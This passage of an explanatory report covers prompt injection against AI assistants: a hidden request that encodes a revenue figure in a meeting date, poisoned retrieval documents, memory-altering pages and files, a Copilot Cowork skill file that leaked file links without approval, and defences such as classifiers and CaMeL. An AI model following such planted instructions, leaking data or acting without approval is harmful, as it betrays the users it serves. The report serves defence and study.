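In this case, the data left through the support system's main function, sending answers to people outside the company. Atlassian tells customers that connected assistants act with the user's existing permissions, and advises them to limit those permissions, review high-impact changes and watch the audit logs. This advice is sensible, but it leaves most of the burden on an engineer who may handle dozens of tickets a day.

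### A meeting date that carries a number

An engineer or careful user who checks every reply would probably still miss a leak that Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft describe.

Bob sends Alice a friendly email asking her to name a day to meet. The email also contains a hidden instruction to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and use that number as the day in the proposed date. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant's search also uses the text of Bob's email, so it finds a message giving the revenue as $7 million. The model drafts a short, polite reply suggesting 7 May. Alice reads it, sees nothing wrong and sends it, which reveals the figure to Bob.

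All three parts of the trifecta are present, but the data leaves in the email that Alice already wanted to send. The email contains no link to remove or image to block. A program that searches outgoing mail for confidential terms would find only a date. Alice is no more able to spot the leak, because the sentence is a good answer to the question she thinks Bob asked. Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL, a design that stops retrieved text from changing an assistant's planned steps, would also let this leak through.

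The channel is narrow. If Bob receives one of $N$ equally likely answers, he can learn at most

$$\log_2 N$$

bits of information. A day of the month gives him about 5 bits, and any date in the coming year gives him about 8.5. A random password of 12 characters contains roughly 79 bits, so Bob would need at least ten such replies to get it, and Alice would probably wonder why he kept rescheduling. An image address can carry hundreds of characters in one request. Covert wording is therefore a poor way to steal a document, but a single number, or a yes or no about whether a takeover is going ahead, can be worth more than most documents.

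The example also has practical weaknesses. Bob must already know what to ask for and choose a code that fits the answer, since a revenue of $45 million has no matching day of the month. If Alice is busy on 7 May and changes the date, Bob would receive a wrong figure with no sign of the error. Bhatt and colleagues present the attack as an illustration and give no success rate. It is strong evidence that a careful reader can approve a leak, but it gives little indication of how often a current model would produce one.

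The check on every participant's permissions would stop this leak, because the software would either leave out the revenue message or ask Alice for explicit consent to use it. Alice would immediately find it odd to be asked whether to use a confidential revenue message in a reply to Bob, but she would see nothing odd in a finished draft that says "How about 7 May?"

### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

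Researchers demonstrated every Microsoft attack described here, and there is no public evidence that criminals have used any of them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Ravia goes further, saying Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Cato said in December that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Varonis describes a demonstration of SearchLeak without mentioning any victims.

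These statements are some evidence that no such thefts occurred. Microsoft runs the servers that relayed the data, and once it knew what to look for, it could have searched its own records for similar requests. Cato and Varonis had a commercial reason to mention any victims they knew of. But neither company could see inside most customers' systems, and victims rarely report a theft designed to leave no visible sign. If 20 companies had lost data in this way, and each had a 5% chance of noticing and saying so, there would still be a 36% chance that none would report it.

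In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported real attempts to manipulate AI systems through instructions planted in web pages. One page was written to get a fraudulent advertisement past an automated reviewer, and others were written to make AI agents carry out payments. So people with criminal aims are using indirect prompt injection, at least against systems that read the web.

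Google's security researchers reported in April that they had searched a large public archive of web pages for text aimed at AI systems. Much of what they found was harmless or self-interested, such as jokes, attempts to discourage AI systems from reading a site, and attempts to improve a company's standing in AI-written answers. Malicious text was a small share of the total and mostly unsophisticated, though that share grew by about a third between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers saw little use of the more advanced theft techniques that security companies had published in 2025.

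This suggests that criminals know about the method but hadn't adopted its more damaging forms on any scale by early 2026. However, the archive covers only public pages. An attacker would reach an assistant like Alice's through private email, shared documents or support tickets, so a targeted attack on one finance department would not appear in the archive.

Attackers may also have easier options. The thieves in the Drift case needed only stolen access tokens. For an injection to work, the assistant has to retrieve and follow it, and the attack has to get past the remaining safeguards. A software update can also stop it from working overnight. As companies protect their credentials better and give assistants more to do, injection could become more attractive by comparison. For now, the attacks described here show that the theft was possible in widely used products, but they are weak evidence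 of how often it happens.

### What a silent theft leaves in the logs

To check for itself whether data was stolen, a company would need records from several places, some outside its control. In an image attack, the employee's browser makes one request to a Microsoft site. The company's network records may show the connection, but it would be hard to spot among the thousands that employees' computers make to Microsoft each day. The stolen data is in the request's full address, which is encrypted in transit, so the company would see it only if its security software decrypts and records web traffic. A Microsoft computer makes the request to the attacker's server, so that request is in Microsoft's records.

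The file and sandbox attacks leave even less evidence. No data passes through the company's network at the moment of theft, so an office firewall has nothing to inspect. The generated file, which contains the outside address, may remain in the employee's storage unless someone deletes it. A sandbox attack might leave only the attacker's email, the stored conversation, and perhaps whatever Microsoft records about the programs it runs.

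Security software on the employee's computer isn't much help either. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (January 2026) described an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The attack took the user's name, location and details from past conversations, and it kept running after the user closed the chat. Security software designed for company computers didn't detect it. On the computer, the attack looked like a browser exchanging data with a Microsoft page, which is normal activity.

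SearchLeak is the easiest of these attacks to find afterwards, because the attacker's instructions were in the link. Varonis recommends searching for Copilot links that contain page code or instructions to put data into an image. Browser histories, email records and web logs may contain the link. Injections in emails are harder to search for. EchoLeak's instructions, for example, read like a message to a colleague.

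The most useful record links what the employee asked to the passages the software retrieved, who wrote them, which tools ran and which addresses the system contacted. An investigator could then look for conversations in which an outsider's email and confidential material entered the context window together, shortly before an unusual request. A company can usually build such a record for an assistant it developed itself, but for one it bought, the record depends on what the supplier logs and shares.

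A leak through the meeting date would be hard to detect even with a complete record. The record would show that Alice asked for a reply to Bob, that the search returned a message about revenue, and that she approved an email proposing 7 May. But searches by meaning often return passages that the answer doesn't need, so many of Alice's replies that leaked nothing would have produced the same kind of record.

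## False answers, altered memory and unauthorised actions

Even if Alice's company closed every route by which data can leave, Bob could still use her assistant against her. Suppose she pays a supplier called Northfield every month, and Bob wants the next payment to go to his own bank account. He only needs the assistant to give Alice his account number instead of Northfield's, or to make the payment to his account itself.

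### False facts without instructions

Bob emails Alice a notice saying that Northfield changed banks in March and giving a new account number. The notice is false. When Alice later asks which account Northfield uses, the software may retrieve the notice, and the model may answer from it. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch the notice, because it contains none. Reducing the assistant's privileges to Bob's, as David C recommends for injected instructions, doesn't help either, because the assistant can give the false answer using only Bob's own email.

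Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for this attack, *document poisoning*. As with an injection, the search has to retrieve the planted text, but the model then has to believe it, in the limited sense of giving the false answer when it reads the text. If $Q$ is the question, $R$ the false answer and $P$ the planted text, the attacker needs

$$P \in \text{top}_k(Q) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{LLM}(Q; P) = R$$

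where $\text{top}_k(Q)$ is the set of passages that the software retrieves. These aims can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question ranks high in the search but persuades the model of nothing. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts. They copied the question into the first part and had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer for the second. If a passage failed to produce the false answer when a model read it alone, they generated another. This took about two attempts on average.

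Researchers planted five texts promoting a false answer to each of 100 factual questions in a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The attacker couldn't read the store or query either the search model or the chat model. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, strong models at the time, each gave the false answer to 97% of the questions, according to an automatic check that counted any reply containing it. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies themselves, they put its rate at 92%.

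Their comparison with simpler attacks, using PaLM 2, shows why both conditions matter:

| What each planted text contained | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The software retrieved five passages per question, the same number that the attacker had planted, so the model usually saw almost only planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The 69% result is compatible with this because, although an average of only 2.4 of the five passages were planted, the other 2.6 didn't necessarily contain the correct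 answer.

A company can therefore make the attack harder by stating important facts in several documents and retrieving more passages than an attacker is likely to plant. The extra passages help only if they address the same fact. The 2025 paper also presents an alternative attack, CorruptRAG, and describes it as more practical. According to the paper, the knowledge planted by CorruptRAG can also change the answers to related questions, so Alice might get the wrong account number when she asks about Northfield's latest invoice.

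The 97% figure is a poor guide to current systems. PoisonedRAG gets its planted texts retrieved by copying the question into them, which usually failed on one of the harder collections in Chang and colleagues' 2026 tests. Getting the model to give the false answer has probably become harder too, but the evidence on recent models is less direct. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks far better than the older GPT-4o in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, but that test planted instructions, so it doesn't show how often Sonnet 5 would repeat a planted false statement.

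Private facts may be easier to falsify than the public ones in these experiments. A model that reads a false claim about a famous company may have learned the truth in training, but it has no such knowledge of Northfield's bank account. The company added retrieval so that the model would answer from documents. If Bob's notice is the only retrieved passage that mentions the account, even an excellent model has little basis for rejecting it.

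The damage also depends on where the attacker can write. Bob's email affects answers drawn from Alice's mailbox, but an employee who edits a shared finance page can mislead everyone whose assistant searches it. Zou and colleagues mention this kind of insider. It helps to restrict who can edit authoritative pages and to take account numbers only from the supplier database. Deleting the false page fixes future searches, but it doesn't correct a report if someone has already pasted the answer into it. If the software indexes that report, the report becomes another apparent source for the false fact.

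### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants keep notes about a user, often called *memory*, and add them to the context window in later conversations. If Bob changes the notes about Alice, he no longer needs the search to retrieve his text, and it can appear there even when Alice asks about something unrelated.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how a web page could alter Microsoft Copilot's memory. The page contains an instruction hidden from human readers. When the user asks Copilot to summarise the page, the software passes the whole page to the model, which treats the hidden text as an order to save a note. The model calls the memory tool and then returns a normal summary, so nothing looks wrong. The note affects later conversations until the user finds it in the settings and deletes it. Changing a password or signing out of every device doesn't remove it, because the attacker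 isn't using the victim's login.

In one demonstration, the researchers planted a note saying that a known security flaw posed no risk. An engineer who asked about that flaw, perhaps weeks after reading the page, could get false reassurance, which can do harm even if no data leaves the company.

Accounts differ on which edition was vulnerable. Varonis names Copilot Personal, the consumer version. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) names both Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. Varonis's account is more reliable because the company found the flaw. Its repeated references to enterprise data may have caused the confusion. An employee can expose such data by connecting a work account to a personal assistant.

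Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company edition, has also had memory problems. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers separate flaws in it and the consumer version, with chapters on memory and persistent attacks. Microsoft has fixed those flaws. It also fixed CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

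ZombieAgent, a set of attacks, used a shared file to change ChatGPT's memory. The security company Radware disclosed it on 8 January 2026, according to SecurityBrief's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026). OpenAI had already tried to keep memory and outside data apart. A chat that had used a connector couldn't then use memory, and ChatGPT couldn't open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector.

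Once the victim gave the file to ChatGPT, the model saved two rules in its memory. The first was to look for an email with a particular subject whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions inside. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The first rule is especially useful to an attacker because the instructions are in the email. Bob could presumably change them by sending a new email with the same subject, without altering ChatGPT's memory again.

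Radware mainly used this to steal data, but it also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. The same method could change a note about which supplier Alice prefers or how she wants invoices approved. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware and Varonis sell security products, but the affected vendors' fixes support both companies' basic claims.

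An assistant can carry planted instructions between conversations even without a memory feature. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across email, calendars and files, keeps no memory between conversations, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. But it automatically finds *custom skills*, files of instructions that users store in their online folders. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), by PromptArmor, a security company that assesses AI products, warns that anyone who can write to that folder can plant a skill that influences every later session. PromptArmor recommends that an administrator review each skill before anyone uses it. Review is slow and makes it less convenient for employees to write their own skills.

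### What permission to act changes

The following cases can all involve the same false Northfield notice. The worst outcome depends on what the software lets the assistant do after reading it.

If the assistant has read-only access, a false answer can cause a serious loss, but only if a person acts on it. Suppose it gives Alice the wrong account number. Bob gets no money unless she copies it into the payment system. She might check an old invoice first, or the system might warn her that the number doesn't match the supplier's record.

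If the assistant can draft a payment for approval, it fills in Northfield's name, the correct amount and Bob's account number. Alice sees a familiar supplier and the sum she expected. Only the account number is wrong, and she probably doesn't know the real one by heart. She can still stop the payment, but she has to notice an error in a completed draft instead of looking up the number herself.

An assistant that can act alone pays the invoice, and Alice may not learn of the mistake until Northfield complains. If the task runs every month, the theft recurs each month. An assistant with permission to edit supplier records could also replace the genuine account number, which would misdirect payments by colleagues who never saw Bob's email. One with permission to delete messages could remove the notice that caused the error.

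A company can often restore an earlier version of a document, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read. Cowork can send messages and edit files, but Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* states that it can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint. If the software enforces that limit, instructions planted in a document can't override it. However, PromptArmor notes that Cowork can reorganise folders across sites and so move confidential files to where more people can open them.

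### The messages Cowork sent without asking

Microsoft's application card calls action approval Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". Cowork is supposed to pause, show the user a preview and get permission before it takes a sensitive action, such as sending an email or posting in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports an exception for messages to the user's own account. Cowork sent these emails and Teams messages immediately, and users had no setting to change this. Willison (2026) wrote about the finding on 26 May. The exception must have seemed harmless, since Alice can already read everything in her own mailbox.

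PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use Cowork to gain access to a victim's files. The victim uploaded an 81-line skill file, five lines of which contained the attack, and later asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork followed the planted lines and obtained download links that would let anyone with the links open the victim's files. It put those links into image addresses in a Teams message to the victim. When the victim opened the message, loading the images sent the links to the attacker's server. Cowork never asked for approval, and its activity log didn't display the contents of the message.

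The attack worked in all five trials, which is enough to show that it didn't succeed by chance but too few to give a precise success rate. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two Claude models the researchers used, and Opus found more documents to expose. Cowork can also run scheduled tasks, so a weekly review could repeat the attack with nobody watching.

PromptArmor presented the finding as a risk in the product's design, not a single bug. Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied publicly about the unapproved messages. It confirmed in August that it had dealt with a separate Cowork flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. Administrators can block file downloads from sensitive sites, which stops Cowork from getting the links, but employees then can't print those files or open them in desktop programs such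 as Word.

An approval prompt for every message would have given the victim a chance to stop this attack, though the victim might not have taken it.

### What people notice before they approve

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note make the assistant copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the assistant made the file.

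The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth, the researchers' own design, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

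| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked steps and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the basic screen, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. More information helped but took longer to read. The researchers' design did better than the full log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this advantage is uncertain, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on links across several steps, the researchers' design and the full log each led to seven wrong approvals out of 30.

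The participants were unpaid volunteers doing invented tasks, and the analysis was exploratory. A finance manager might do better because she knows her suppliers. But half of the requests in the study were harmful, which should have kept people alert. At work, almost every request is genuine, so approving without reading usually does no harm.

If Alice handled 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 was harmful, she would see a harmful one about every five weeks. At the speeds in the study, handling them would take her 11 minutes a day with the basic screen and 22 minutes with the researchers' version. She might stop reading the requests because checking them takes time every day and so few are harmful.

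*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from people who use agents to handle files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. These counts don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, since people seldom file a report when nothing goes wrong.

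Cowork offers a "Don't ask again" button, which skips later prompts for similar actions in the same conversation. Limiting it to one conversation is sensible, but a long conversation can contain many actions. PromptArmor advises companies to prohibit using the button for actions that send, schedule or change something. This keeps the check in place, but people see more prompts and may pay less attention to each one. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users that they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf and should always review the details.

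Better warnings can help somewhat. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception through an AI agent, and recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy. Interruptions are probably best kept for rare, high-stakes actions, such as paying a new account. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, notes that commercial agents usually offer only a choice between constant permission requests and letting another AI system decide.

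Software can also use a fixed rule to block an action before anyone sees a prompt. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor tracked which data had gone into each file and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or lacked enough evidence. For one agent, the monitor reduced the share of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

Human approval therefore solves only part of the problem. It works best when the error is visible on the screen and the approver has a reason to look, as with an email addressed to a stranger. It works badly when the harm lies in an earlier step, or when the reply looks innocent, like the meeting date that carries a revenue figure. In the Northfield case, a preview of the supplier, amount and account number would give Alice little sign that anything was wrong. She would be much more likely to notice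 if the screen also showed that the account number came from an outside email and differed from the one she paid last month.

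## Defences against prompt injection and what they achieve

Alice often won't notice a harmful action on an approval screen, so most defences try to stop an injection before it reaches her. Some make the model less likely to follow instructions in Bob's planted text. The software can mark the text as untrusted, a separate program can scan it, or the model's maker can train the model to give such text less authority. Other defences limit what the model can do if it follows the planted instructions, for example by keeping confidential documents out of its context window.

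The difference matters because Bob can try again. Suppose a defence leaves each attempt with a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A defence ten times better, with a failure rate of 0.1%, reduces Bob's chance of success to about 10%, but he can get back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails. The repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 showed that simple repetition helps less than this formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better. Repetition doesn't help Bob against a limit enforced by ordinary software, provided the limit covers the route he is using and has no bugs.

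### Marking text and ranking instructions

When Alice asks for a reply to Bob's email, the software can put markers around the email and add a standing instruction not to obey anything between them. This is called *spotlighting*. Some versions also encode the outside text so that it looks different from Alice's words. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats Alice's request after Bob's email, which makes hers the last instruction in the context window. Both methods need few resources and work with any model.

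However, the model still has to use the text between the markers. If Bob presents his extra demand as a step needed to finish the reply, the model may treat it as part of Alice's task.

Model makers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The maker's rules come first, then the company's standing instructions, then the user's request, and finally text from documents and tools. The maker trains the model on examples where these levels conflict until it usually follows the higher one. A company using the model gets this benefit without doing any fine-tuning.

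*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested related training on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers trained the model to follow its system prompt more reliably, then ran it on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo. This widely used test has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, workplace chat, banking and travel, with hostile instructions hidden in the material the assistant reads. The training cut the attack success rate from 4.2% to 0.9%, and a second round, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, cut it to zero. The model completed 25% of user tasks before training, 32% after the first round and 28% after the second. These results are encouraging, but the test was mild because the tasks were easy and few attacks succeeded even before the training.

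Ranking also can't distinguish Bob's request for the revenue from the same request by Alice's manager, because both arrive as retrieved text and so get the lowest rank.

### Injection classifiers

A company can add an injection classifier, like the one in Copilot, without changing the rest of its assistant, and can update the classifier whenever new attacks appear.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose that one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary emails. For every attack it catches, it will block about 100 genuine messages. Someone has to check those messages, or the assistant has to do without them. A company will probably make the classifier more lenient, which makes it easier for attacks that read like office work to get through. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past Microsoft's classifier with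 such wording.

Some detectors test how a document affects a model's behaviour instead of judging the document's wording. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the document. MELON runs the assistant once with the user's request and once with a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant tries to send the same email both times, the instruction to send it probably came from the document.

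### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. It used an attack chosen to suit each defence and considerable computing power.

The automated attacks work in a loop. A program writes a hostile text, tries it on the defended model and scores the result, then uses the best attempts to write new ones. In some tests a language model rewrote the texts, and in others training adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour texts that worked.

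Ten of the defences dealt mainly with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks. The table shows the automated results for nine of the ten.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
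| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

The researchers measured Data Sentinel differently, but their attack bypassed it in every case. Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often, as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against it.

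More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset that people also attempted. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's, which makes repeating the user's request pointless as a defence.

These attackers had feedback that Bob lacks. Competitors could watch the assistant's tool calls, and the automated attacks on classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Bob might see only Alice's reply, if she sends one. But if her company uses a commercial product, he can practise on his own subscription, which reduces the attackers' advantage over him.

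Five of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, a rival approach that the study didn't attack. This may have influenced which defences they attacked, but it doesn't account for the results, since they checked every successful attack by hand. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth using against unsophisticated attackers, and most of the hostile text that Google's researchers found on public web pages in early 2026 was unsophisticated.

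### How much depends on wording

Attackers may not even need a clever search. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim gave an assistant a fake secret and told it to send the secret only to one trusted address. They then asked it to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. GPT-4o never leaked the secret when the instructions openly tried to obtain it, in ten different ways. But it leaked the secret in all 20 trials when the instructions described the secret as a routine checksum that the summary had to include.

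Five other wordings of the checksum attack had success rates from 0% to 100%. An attacker who picked one at random succeeded 52% of the time, but one who tried three succeeded about 96% of the time. Finding a new pretext that worked was much harder. The researchers wrote 13 new pretexts, and none worked in 130 trials.

Instructing GPT-4o to protect the secret made little difference. Across eight versions of the attack, the success rate was 31.9% with this rule and 38.1% without it. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the rule to forbid signing, encoding, logging, appending or transmitting the secret "in any form", and none of 120 attacks worked. When they dropped the catch-all phrase and kept a list of forbidden actions, the success rate rose to 48.8%.

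The narrower rule clearly didn't protect the secret. It may not have been worse than the original, because two identical runs of the experiment gave results as different as 31.9% and 40%. Both rules would look sensible to a manager, who would have to test them to find out which one worked. The broad rule is also easier to write for a password than for company data. Alice can't forbid her assistant to transmit the revenue figure in any form, because she needs to send it to her manager.

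The six models in the study were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small open models, all first released in 2023 or 2024. They were about two to three years old when the study appeared, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

The researchers also tried some of the pages on ChatGPT itself, which didn't leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. With so few trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 7.4%. The researchers couldn't tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else had stopped the attack.

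GPT-4o mini, used as a classifier with instructions describing this type of attack, flagged all 80 reworded pages it checked and no clean ones. Detecting an injection is apparently easier for a model than resisting one while doing another task. A classifier without such specific instructions might miss more. Training models to resist injections generalised poorly. A model trained with SecAlign resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials but leaked the secret in 32.5% of the reworded attacks.

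### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Designers can restrict what the model is able to do instead of relying on it to recognise an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and elsewhere that recommends this. Their designs prevent an assistant from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a detailed design of this kind from Google DeepMind. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example in which Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the document he wanted at their last meeting. The document's title and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

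A *planner* model first receives Alice's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program:

```
notes = read_meeting_notes()
title = reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
file = find_document(title)
send_email(address, file)
```

The rest then happens as follows:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can call tools.
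2. It passes the notes to the *reader*, a second model that has no tools. The reader returns a title and an address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their labels.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy can allow the email or block it, or Alice can decide.

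An instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planner never receives the notes, but it can still affect the values. Someone who edits the notes could replace Bob's address with their own, and the correct program would then send them the document. Willison's original 2023 design had a planner and a reader but no defence against this. CaMeL adds the labels and policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as small programs that receive the requested action, its details and their labels. One policy might allow emails only to addresses that Alice already knows.

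### What CaMeL costs in completed work

Published accounts of CaMeL agree on its security but differ on how well it performs ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and performed comparably on ordinary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% but cites an unrelated paper for it. In a test for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%).

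The 30% figure probably understates what a well-prepared system would achieve. It comes from a paper presenting a competing defence, which completed 59 tasks, and the researchers had to adapt CaMeL to run the test. CaMeL also needs unusually thorough documentation. Its planner writes the program before any tool has run, so the documentation must specify what form each result will take.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) provided this documentation and used newer models. On 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. One of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, but the results are unfavourable to it.

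Most of the failures happened because the assistant couldn't change its plan. An ordinary assistant can add a step when a tool's result shows that one is needed, but CaMeL can follow only the paths that its planner anticipated. It can handle "Reply to Bob" much better than "Deal with this morning's emails", because the right steps for the second request depend on what the senders ask for. Any design that chooses steps based on an email's contents also gives the sender some influence over those steps.

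Many assistants divide work among several agents, which creates another problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to such a system and ran 949 attacks against each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent separately | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
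| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When CaMeL protected each agent separately, a few attacks still worked. One agent copied text from a web page into its request to another agent, and the second agent's planner treated that text as a trusted instruction. The extended version fixes this by sending outside text through a separate channel that the planner can't access.

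GPT-5.5's perfect score on AgentDojo without CaMeL reflects the weakness of the attacks more than the security of the model, since attackers beat it on Anthropic's July benchmark. AgentDojo can still reveal a weak defence, but if none of its attacks succeed against a strong model, that is no longer good evidence that the model is secure.

CaMeL also requires more computation. In tests with assistants that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style design multiplied token use by 1.88. Fides, a system from Microsoft researchers that also tracks labels, multiplied it by 29.6 because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

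### Information-flow labels and the meeting date

CaMeL's labels are an example of *information-flow control*, an older idea in computer security. The software records who may read each piece of data and applies the same restrictions to anything derived from it. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then a text $y$ made from several inputs has the readers

$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

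The software sends $y$ only to people in $R(y)$. Alice and Bob may both read Bob's email, but only Alice and the finance department may read the message about revenue. The software can therefore send a reply that draws on both only to Alice, not to Bob.

A policy can also use labels to stop the assistant from paying an account whose number came from an outsider's email. But this doesn't help if the assistant displays the number and Alice copies it into the payment system herself.

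Bhatt and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who devised the meeting-date attack, argue that it would still work against CaMeL. Alice's request already requires the assistant to search her mailbox, write a reply and send it, so Bob doesn't need to add a step. The reader receives Bob's hidden instruction along with the revenue message and returns a friendly sentence proposing 7 May. They also argue that covert encoding can defeat CaMeL's policies.

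The objection is right that a fixed program doesn't stop this leak on its own, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies. A policy that searches the reply for confidential words would miss the date, but one that checks the labels can block it without recognising the revenue figure, because "7 May" inherits the same restrictions as "$7 million".

However, a strict label policy would block many ordinary replies, since Alice's assistant often draws on messages that Bob can't open. The company would probably let Alice approve exceptions. She would see a harmless-looking sentence about a meeting and approve it, and Bob would get the figure. The objection is therefore strong against CaMeL as a busy company would probably configure it, but much weaker if it allowed no exceptions.

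Labels can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, so a value can keep a trusted label even though untrusted text influenced it. Tallam and Miller point out that data can also leak through how many times a program repeats a step, what errors the step produces and how long it takes. For example, a program that contacts an outside website once for each name on a confidential list reveals the length of the list.

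### Blocking outbound requests

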